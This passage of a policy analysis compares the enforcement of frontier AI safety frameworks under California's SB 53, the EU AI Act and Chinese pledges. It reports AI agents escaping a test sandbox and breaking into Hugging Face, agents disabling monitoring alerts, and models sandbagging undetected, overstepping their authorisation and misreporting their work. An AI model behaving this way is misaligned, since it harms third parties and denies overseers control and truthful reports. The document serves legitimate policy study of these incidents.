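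The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Because the companies had different strengths, Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a hypothetical company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. This "peer ceiling" was 51%, nearly three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who audits | 20% | 75% |
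| Treatment, meaning safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation, including thresholds | 17% | 28% |

METR counts all twelve frameworks as addressing accountability, but a framework can do that by stating that the company intends to hold itself accountable, without making anyone responsible for it. The governance scores show how little this gives outsiders to rely on. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic documented something like a senior executive in charge of risk.

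Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Some had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification. Such changes should be harder to make unnoticed under SB 53, which requires companies to publish a justification for material changes, and under the EU Code, which requires a changelog for the regulator.

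SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, one of the twelve assessed. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involves subjective judgement. Several companies have since replaced the frameworks that these percentages describe, and SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026.

### What earns a high grade

The Future of Life Institute grades companies as well as their documents. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including chatbots' harm to users, whistleblowing, military work and frameworks. Each reviewer graded only the areas within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

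| Developer | Safety framework | Risk assessment | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | 2.01 |
| Meta | C- | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | F | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | D- | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.33 |

Z.ai and Alibaba have no framework, but they received passing framework grades and ranked above xAI overall. The reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams and for signing the Chinese commitments, though one reviewer called those commitments generic. The institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation. It gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law so that they wouldn't judge the companies only by Western publication habits. That seems fair, but it means the framework grade doesn't measure only frameworks.

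xAI's grade shows that numbers aren't enough either. Graders generally want measurable thresholds, and xAI has more of them than most. The reviewers still found that no procedure connected crossing a threshold to a decision about release, and judged the thresholds "effectively non-binding". METR, looking for the same element, had counted xAI among the nine companies with conditions for halting a release. If Orrery wrote "twice the normal success rate" and then promised nothing about what would follow, METR could record a threshold and SaferAI could give some credit for the number, but the biologists' hundred hours of testing would never have to happen.

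The graders agree that Anthropic's framework is the best of a weak group, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they did not work separately. The institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence, though its own panel decided the grades. Both organisations also favour strong precautions. One of the institute's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused the companies of "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Someone who thinks severe risks are unlikely could accept every fact in the index and still give different grades.

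Both assessments found that companies have become less willing to commit to pausing. The institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic (in its 2026 rewrite), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues had warned that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry. If every company commits to pausing only when its rivals do, no company is required to pause first.

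### Why a good document doesn't show safe conduct

A company can quickly raise its SaferAI score by adding written commitments. Orrery, for example, would meet more of the criteria if it added a sentence promising an annual audit, even if it had not yet hired an auditor. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a written commitment may not reflect what a company does, and that they assess whether commitments are present, not how good they are. A score can also understate what a company does, because a careful company may do more than it is willing to promise in writing, especially now that California can penalise it for breaking its commitments.

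The institute's risk assessment grades more closely reflect what companies do, since they concern tests that companies have run on their current models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for risk assessment, though their framework grades differed. The reviewers thought OpenAI's testing was the strongest of the three and Anthropic's framework the best. They also found that no company had run a trial with human volunteers, like Orrery's, on the flagship models in the index.

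Even these grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. The institute assumes that official reports are truthful because it can't verify them, and it acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. Companies' self-reports can be generous. Based on survey answers, the earlier edition recorded both Anthropic and xAI as having "substantially implemented" their frameworks, but in the 2026 edition the institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

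OpenAI's C+ for its framework, the second-highest grade, came out in July 2026, the same month its models broke into Hugging Face. One incident doesn't prove that a framework is bad, and nobody knows how many incidents a weaker one would have allowed. But an investor or regulator who had treated the grade as a measure of how well OpenAI controlled its models would have been badly misled.

### Methods that nobody has settled

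Some of the vagueness in companies' frameworks is reasonable because nobody yet knows how to do better. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the research on each stage of managing risk, from planning to mitigation, and finds unresolved problems at every stage, including how to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, how much risk to accept, and how to decide on deployment. Until these problems are solved, a company can choose a precise threshold but can't show that it is the right one.

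Part of the trouble is that most standards for AI risk assume a narrow system with a known purpose. The maker of an insulin pump knows who will use it and can work through what happens if it delivers too much insulin. Orrery can't list its model's uses in the same way, because the model might translate a contract or help plan an experiment. Pump makers can also learn from past failures. Stelling and colleagues point out that aviation and similar industries improved their safety practices by studying accidents, which is a poor method for harms that could be irreversible or global.

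Test scores may also understate what an advanced model can do, because the model might deliberately hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. If Orrery's volunteers did only 1.4 times as well with the model, that might be its true effect, or the model might have been sandbagging. A safety margin helps only if Orrery has some idea of how much the model could be hiding.

Ziosi and colleagues divide the open problems into three kinds, and the division helps show which vagueness is excusable. Some problems exist because scientists disagree on the answer. Others arise because the AI industry's practices conflict with established risk management. The third kind is failure to carry out measures that experts already agree on, which better science wouldn't fix.

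SaferAI's scores fit this division fairly well. The peer ceiling for risk analysis was only 28%, so even a company that copied its competitors' best thresholds would score badly. The ceiling for governance was 75%, and most companies were far below it. Orrery can't reliably prove that the right threshold is twice the normal success rate rather than three times, but it doesn't need new science to name the person who can stop a release, or to pay an auditor to check that the biologists finished their hundred hours.

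## Who checks compliance and what follows a breach

Suppose Orrery, the invented developer, stops its outside biologists' work after sixty of the promised hundred hours and releases its model anyway. It will face consequences only if somebody finds out, has the power to act and thinks the case is worth bringing. Enforcement falls mainly to the attorney general in California and to the AI Office in the EU. Nobody enforces the Chinese industry pledges, though the Chinese state has other ways to put pressure on a company.

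### California's enforcer and its penalty

Only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its framework or failing to report. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. If Orrery had revenue of $10 billion last year, that maximum is less than it took in during an average hour. The act doesn't define a single violation, so a court might treat the missing forty hours as one breach or several.

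The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. A smaller developer that hid a serious incident would break the law but face no fine under SB 53. Rivals, customers and victims cannot sue under the act, but whistleblowers can if their employer retaliates against them.

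Finding a breach is harder than punishing one. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves the state to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries about internal use, but SB 53 doesn't require it to compare them with the company's framework. The state would probably never learn of the sixty hours if Orrery's staff kept quiet.

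### The Midas Project's complaints

The best-documented accusation that a developer has broken its own framework came from the Midas Project, a small nonprofit. In September 2026, it alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times that year. It needed only published documents to make its case.

The complaint concerns OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company published in May to meet SB 53's requirements and which is missing from the Future of Life Institute's June inventory. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI undertook to assess each new model for cyber offence, CBRN risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign it a tier from one to three in each category, with different safeguards for each tier. These four categories are the EU Code's compulsory risks, so OpenAI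 has a public framework that covers manipulation, even though its older Preparedness Framework does not.

The Midas Project found no such tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI instead assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cyber capabilities. But the Midas Project says that framework does not assess loss of control, which had just occurred in OpenAI's own test environment.

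OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks and said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements.

That reply suggests OpenAI makes its decisions under one document and has written another mainly for regulators, which is close to what critics mean by shared paperwork. It doesn't settle the legal question, because OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately and so may have kept its promise to assess its models. But SB 53 separately requires large developers to summarize any catastrophic-risk assessment when they release a new frontier model, and loss of control can fall within the law's definition of catastrophic risk. If OpenAI made no such assessment, it seems to have broken its own framework.

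The missing manipulation tiers are a weaker basis for a case. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, and manipulation usually falls outside the law's definition of that term. A company that copies a European category into its Californian framework may therefore have made a promise that California can't enforce.

Three releases with four missing tiers each make twelve omissions. OpenAI could face at most $12 million in penalties if a court counted every omission as a violation, or $3 million if it counted each release once. The Midas Project can't bring the case itself. It can only publish its analysis and hope the attorney general acts on it.

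Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that companies are free to choose their own rules and only have to follow them. The complaint partly supports the law's defenders, because OpenAI's published promise gave an outsider something specific to cite. If OpenAI had promised only to "consider relevant risks", the Midas Project would have had a much weaker basis for its complaint.

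### Why the attack on Hugging Face was not a reportable incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models' hacking ability in an environment meant to be isolated. Agents running on the models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The state alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

California officials said this event didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, though it looks like the sort of event an AI safety law should bring to the government's attention. Two of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident, stolen or altered model weights and loss of control, require death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either. A third applies only when a mass-casualty or billion-dollar risk has materialised.

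The category for deception comes closest, but it requires a materially increased catastrophic risk and excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit. A critic could argue that a hacking test isn't designed to elicit an escape. The state could answer that breaking out of a flawed environment isn't necessarily deception, and that an attack on one company's servers doesn't show a greater danger of mass casualties. Both readings are defensible, and that ambiguity is a flaw in a rule that gives a company 15 days to decide whether to report.

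Legislators partly created this gap late in the bill's passage, when they limited some incident categories to actual harm. A near miss now goes unreported unless it fits the deception category. The transparency report does not close the gap, because it is due only when a developer releases a model.

SB 53 still required OpenAI, as a large developer, to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use and to follow what it wrote. The attack could therefore have involved a breach of the framework without being a reportable incident. To prove a breach, the state would have to identify a specific promise in the framework and show that OpenAI broke it.

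OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily, and Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. But according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, companies often revealed other escapes weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

The amendment OpenAI requested in August would close part of the gap. It refers to breaching another organisation's security and compromising its confidential information, which fits the attack on Hugging Face but would miss some similar incidents. An agent that took over its own developer's systems would not have attacked another organisation, and one that disrupted a hospital's website without reading any records might not have compromised confidential information.

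In an executive order of 18 September, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to consider adding loss-of-control incidents such as this one to the definition of a critical safety incident, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). An incident could then qualify without an injury or a stolen secret. But if every minor escape counted, the Office of Emergency Services could receive more reports than it could usefully read. OpenAI has told the attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

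### The lawsuit of 16 November 2026

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code (which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices) and section 3494 of the Civil Code (which lets public authorities act against a public nuisance), but not SB 53.

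The state could still use SB 53 in the case by presenting a violation of it as an unlawful business practice, because the "unlawful" part of section 17200 lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of another statute. Press accounts describe different grounds. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements about safety and of letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The nuisance claim is that these risks to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweigh the social value of unsafe testing.

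The older laws have practical advantages for the state. It is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum, but an unfair-competition case can include many violations. With two named defendants, 200 violations by each would come to $1 million. The state also wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, whereas SB 53 provides only a civil penalty for violating a framework.

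The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. SB 53 was meant to punish that kind of failure, but it only requires a company to follow its published framework, not all its internal rules. The same evidence might therefore support a claim under SB 53 if the policies were part of OpenAI's framework, but the state would have to rely on the older laws if they were confidential procedures.

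Safety promises may have had some legal force even before SB 53, because a state can use ordinary consumer law to accuse a company of misleading people when it publicly promises careful testing and does something else. SB 53 makes the company put its promises in writing and removes the need to show that breaking them was unfair or misleading.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack. No court has ruled on any of the allegations. IBTimes UK notes that the figure of more than 80 losses of control comes from OpenAI and doesn't mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

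The dispute over information may matter most for judging California's system. The state got that figure from OpenAI through its own investigation, not through SB 53's public reports. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state is right, a company can comply with a transparency law without giving the law's main enforcer the facts it needs.

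One allegation fits SB 53's deception category better than the original attack does. According to the Associated Press, Bonta pointed out that OpenAI had reported in October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This happened in ordinary use, not in a test of whether models would deceive their overseers. SB 53 would require OpenAI to report it to the state if the agents used deception and their conduct showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The public can't tell whether OpenAI did so, because incident reports are confidential.

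Other states besides California are asking questions. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that fifteen states have jointly demanded answers from OpenAI about the attack. A state can demand answers without its own version of SB 53, although such a law would give it a framework to compare them with.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

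The European Commission has stronger powers. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it require a developer to hand over documents and information about a general-purpose model. If those aren't enough to judge compliance, Article 92 lets the Commission test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93, it can tell a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

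Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Orrery had a turnover of €10 billion, its maximum fine would be €300 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the developer intentionally or negligently breached its duties under the Act, ignored an information request, gave misleading answers, refused access to a model or failed to carry out a required measure.

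The fine for withholding information is the clearest contrast with California. If Orrery sent the AI Office a few blog posts in reply to a proper request for its test records, the Commission could fine it for the inadequate reply without first proving that the tests were inadequate. Orrery could challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, so the penalty might not be immediate, but withholding the records would still be a considerable risk.

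If the Commission is considering measures over a serious systemic risk, the Act also lets the developer offer specific steps to reduce it, and the Commission can make that offer binding. Orrery, for example, might offer to complete the missing forty hours before giving any new customers access to the model. If the Commission made that promise binding, it would have more force than the original one in Orrery's Framework, because breaking the Code isn't automatically a breach of the Act.

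The Commission sent information requests to developers, including Chinese firms, in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers began. An information request falls well short of a finding that a developer broke the law. A fine within the first four months would have been surprisingly quick, so the lack of one so far is little evidence of how strict the Commission will be. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so part of the market is not yet subject to full enforcement.

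The EU's incident rules fit an attack like July's better than California's do. OpenAI has signed the Code, which requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models within five days, even if nobody was hurt. But the incident rules concern models on the market, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that one of the two models involved had not been released to the public. OpenAI could argue that the rules did not cover the unreleased model, though that would be harder to argue for the other.

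Officials need technical expertise to use these powers well. An official who asks for Orrery's test records has to judge whether the biologists' methods were sensible, as well as check that the company filled in every section of its Model Report.

### What the Chinese pledges have behind them

Neither the AIIA nor the CnAISDA commitments set a penalty for companies that break them. CAICT can use its questionnaires and tests to compare companies. But when it rated two coding models high risk in 2025, the pledges did not require their developers to fix or withdraw them.

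A Chinese company might still hesitate to do so. A developer that needs the government's approval for its next chatbot has a good reason to answer a questionnaire from a ministry think tank. AIIA's earlier pledges also came before binding rules, so companies may want to show that they can be trusted to regulate themselves.

This leverage could be more powerful than a $1 million fine, but it is very hard to observe. If the authorities quietly told a company to delay a model, outsiders might not learn whether the concern was a cyberattack or an embarrassing political answer. A company can't easily predict which broken safety promises would get it into trouble, because the pledges don't specify any. The registration system applies to services offered to the public, so it doesn't cover a model that a developer keeps for its own research.

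The planned mandatory standard for agents would place a binding safety duty on Chinese developers, which neither set of pledges does, if its final text sets limits and lets a regulator punish breaches. Until then, the strongest state checks apply mainly to content, and the commitments on severe risks depend on cooperation.

### Regulating auditors before requiring audits

Outside auditors could make up for some of what regulators lack. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that regulate this new profession. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," said Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

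Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two California laws. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state from 1 January 2029 if they check whether an AI company's internal controls meet state law. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations" with government credentials. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Newsom's order moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

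An audit of Orrery's compliance with its SB 53 framework would probably count. The auditor couldn't have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, check its own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had been materially responsible at Orrery for the subject of the audit. It would have to record its results and any remedies, and keep the report and supporting documents for at least ten years. An investigator could then see, years later, what the auditor knew about the sixty hours.

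Companies also have an incentive to volunteer for audits, because one of the laws allows an audit to help reduce their liability for harm. This could encourage thorough audits, but it could also lead companies to look for lenient ones, which is the danger Krawiec identified in laws that reward internal compliance programmes.

Bauer-Kahan herself has pointed out the main conflict of interest, which is that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). If one firm tells Orrery that it did sixty hours of testing instead of a hundred, and another is willing to call the testing "substantially complete", Orrery may hire the second firm next year. Registration and independence rules can disqualify auditors with obvious conflicts, but the remaining auditors will still want to keep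 their clients.

Illinois will require audits from 2028. California's legislators deleted the same requirement from SB 53, where it would have started in 2030.

The EU Code already commits signatories to using independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. One is for "similarly safe or safer" models. The other applies if a signatory searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator, but it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception is reasonable while few people can do the work, but it means a shortage of evaluators weakens the rule. As in California, the company chooses who examines it.

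An evaluator and an auditor may also look for different things. An evaluator might show that Orrery's model gives novices dangerous help, while an auditor might show that Orrery ran sixty hours of tests instead of the required hundred. Orrery could therefore pass an audit with a very lax framework, or fail one even though its model turns out to be harmless.

### What verification would take

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published on 10 November 2026, starts from the fact that the companies hold much of the expertise. It describes a bargain in which companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence, while public bodies get the power to check their claims. California has put more of the companies' part into law than of the public bodies' power to check. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want the state to strengthen the organisations that can evaluate models,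 ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research.

The state also has to sort the incident reports it receives, deciding which need a call that night and which can wait for the annual statistics. An official who can't tell a harmless software fault from an early loss of control may get that wrong in either direction.

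People with those skills are scarce, and they move between employers. One member of Carnegie's writing group has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services. Cuéllar, who also co-led the state's expert group, has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the advisers, has joined OpenAI. These moves show how few people there may be to staff an independent profession, and why a 12-month gap between working for a company and auditing it could be hard to maintain. They don't show that the advice was biased, since all three did the work before they moved.

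To check Orrery's hundred hours of testing properly, an auditor would need the testers' records, some assurance that the testers were competent, and proof that they tested the version Orrery later released. These requests are demanding but ordinary. However, SB 53 contains no standard for deciding whether a hundred hours was enough, so even an excellent auditor can only confirm that a company did what it chose to promise.

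On 18 November, Newsom's experts proposed changing that. Under their recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified ways to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would also be able to cap the use of AI to design its successors. These are proposals, and the legislature has already removed audits from one bill.

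### Where enforcement divides the three

| | California | EU | Chinese pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supervises | Attorney general, while the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | AI Office, for the Commission | Nobody, though CAICT collects disclosures |
| What they receive without asking | Published frameworks and model reports, summaries on internal use, reportable incidents | Signatories' full Frameworks, Model Reports and serious-incident reports | What companies choose to disclose |
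| How they get more | Subpoena, and a court if the company resists | Information requests and tests of the model, backed by fines | Requests and voluntary cooperation |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| Power to stop a model | None in SB 53, but a court might act under other laws | Can require restriction, withdrawal or recall | None in the pledges, but the state can refuse to register a public service |
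| Outside checks | Only those the developer promises | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | No duty |
| Known record by late November 2026 | Complaints by a watchdog, and a lawsuit whose caption cites other laws | Information requests | Questionnaires and tests |

California and the EU differ more in enforcement than in the subjects their frameworks cover. The same broken promise could cost Orrery $1 million in California and, if it also breached the AI Act, €300 million in the EU. Only the EU regulator routinely receives the full framework, and only it can require a recall without relying on another law. That difference would shrink considerably if California adopted its experts' recommendations.

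For severe risks, China lacks, first of all, a duty specific enough to enforce. The CnAISDA text doesn't commit a company to a threshold or to stopping when a model crosses one, so even a supervisor with the Commission's powers could do very little with it. Adding a large fine would mostly punish companies that had skipped testing altogether or lied about it.

California, the EU and China differ much more in their enforcement powers than in their enforcement records so far. There is no sign that a developer in any of the three has paid a penalty for breaking its own safety framework. That is weak evidence that the frameworks are only paperwork, since SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the Commission's powers are newer still. But California's best test so far, an attack that everyone including OpenAI treated as serious, ended up in court under a consumer law and the law of nuisance.

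## Whether frameworks change what developers do

No regulator has yet made a developer keep to its framework, but a framework can still matter if a company's managers follow it. OpenAI's decisions about its Astra models in the second half of 2026 are publicly documented in detail. They are hard to interpret because a threshold, a serious incident, new legal duties and fierce competition all affected OpenAI within a few months.

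### A threshold and an attack in one summer

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI may not deploy a "High" model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A "Critical" model needs such safeguards during development too, even if the company never plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

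On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. It had also stopped some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both Astra's possible capabilities and the attack as reasons for slowing down, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links that pause more directly to the attack. A company with no framework might also have stopped training to repair its systems after its agents had broken into another company,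 so the pause is weak evidence that the critical threshold mattered.

The monitoring rules are better evidence. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a model with tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It had rated Sol only High, so this rule doesn't depend on the Critical threshold. Once OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, and gave the threshold as the reason. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% as much as the work it covers. OpenAI might have watched its most capable model more closely regardless of its rating, but the timing and the stated reason both suggest that the threshold prompted the change.

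OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model, as GPT-6 Astra, two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, and warned other customers that its safety checks might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. The framework seems to have made OpenAI delay and restrict Astra, but it didn't prevent its release.

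Whether it should have done so depends on what "sufficiently minimize" means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get past its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol, and OpenAI has other filters to catch what the model doesn't refuse. But if the critique is right, OpenAI had not committed beforehand to any figure that Astra had to meet.

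OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI replied that these were adversarial tests and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security restrictions. But in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI's own leadership judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and a stricter judge could have decided that they weren't yet.

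OpenAI had also made its rule easier to satisfy before Astra existed. The 2023 version allowed release only if a model's risk was medium or lower after safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the revised version let OpenAI consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI didn't use this option for Astra, but it shows how much a company can change a limit before any model reaches it.

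### What the law added

OpenAI's four announcements about Astra between 7 August and 3 September cite the Preparedness Framework and don't mention SB 53 or the EU Code. The laws may still have had an influence, since a company may prefer to present a legal precaution as its own choice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the document to check, because it is both the company's framework under SB 53 and its public summary of the Framework it keeps under the EU Code.

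Its highest cyber tier has nearly the same wording as the Critical threshold. It also says OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. If OpenAI had released Astra in August without further safeguards, California could have argued that the company had broken this promise. The law therefore gave OpenAI an additional reason to restrict the release, though OpenAI still decided how much risk was acceptable.

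The law probably had less to do with the pauses in internal work. The Frontier Governance Framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released. It applies to internal use only in some cases, for risks from a model getting around oversight. The promise to protect a Critical model during development comes from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as sometimes going beyond legal requirements. The full version that OpenAI gives the AI Office may include more on development, because the EU Code's rule on acceptable risk also covers it.

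The text also weakens the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI did not publish a manipulation tier for each new model. It sets three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. The omission therefore looks less like a broken promise than press accounts of the complaint suggested.

A later incident tested a promise that OpenAI had made outside both frameworks. In August it said staff should pause any activity that its monitoring system flagged as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 20 September a research model in training got around network controls and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the alert came after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If the alert belonged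 to the most serious category, to which the 30-minute limit applied, OpenAI acted about two hours too late.

OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's later account. OpenAI also built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The pause was caused by an incident rather than a capability threshold. Because the 30-minute rule appeared in a blog post, California would struggle to treat a breach of it as a breach of the SB 53 framework.

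### The model OpenAI withheld

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had improved in some ways, but Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done (The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). In tests it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or gave an inaccurate account of its work. The incident of 20 September involved a different model, so the test results seem to have been the immediate reason for scrapping the release.

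The decision hurt OpenAI because it became public the day before the company's developer conference, where it usually presents new products. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution. It was apologising that same week for its models' unauthorised access to Australian government websites, and a new model that exceeded its instructions could have made matters worse.

The decision is good evidence that safety testing can stop a release, but much weaker evidence that a written limit stopped this one. Jain's reasons concerned the model's behaviour rather than the capabilities covered by the Critical cyber threshold. The framework may still have contributed, because OpenAI's safeguards for Critical models must address unauthorised actions, among other dangers. But Jain spoke only of "an extremely high bar", and the loss-of-control tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework, most of which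 OpenAI calls exploratory, don't include a test score at which it would withhold a model.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it confirmed that it had scrapped GPT-6.1. The system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when reporting its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short. The release would be consistent with the decision to scrap GPT-6.1 if GPT-6.2 is far better than GPT-6.1 in this area and only slightly worse than GPT-6. But OpenAI hasn't published a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether it fixed the problem or lowered its standard.

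California had sued OpenAI the day before, which evidently didn't stop the release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release also came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, amid competition for business customers. That gave OpenAI a reason to hurry, but it doesn't show that the company lowered its standards.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for withholding the model but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for such a decision. The release of GPT-6.2 supports this argument, since OpenAI rejected one model and judged the next one good enough by a standard that only OpenAI could see.

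### Anthropic's safeguards and its lost pledge to pause

Anthropic added biological safeguards once a model reached CB-1, a threshold in its own policy. By August 2025 it had already applied extra protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. OpenAI also announced stronger safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology. In each case, a company with a framework saw a dangerous capability approaching and added protection, which is how a framework is meant to work.

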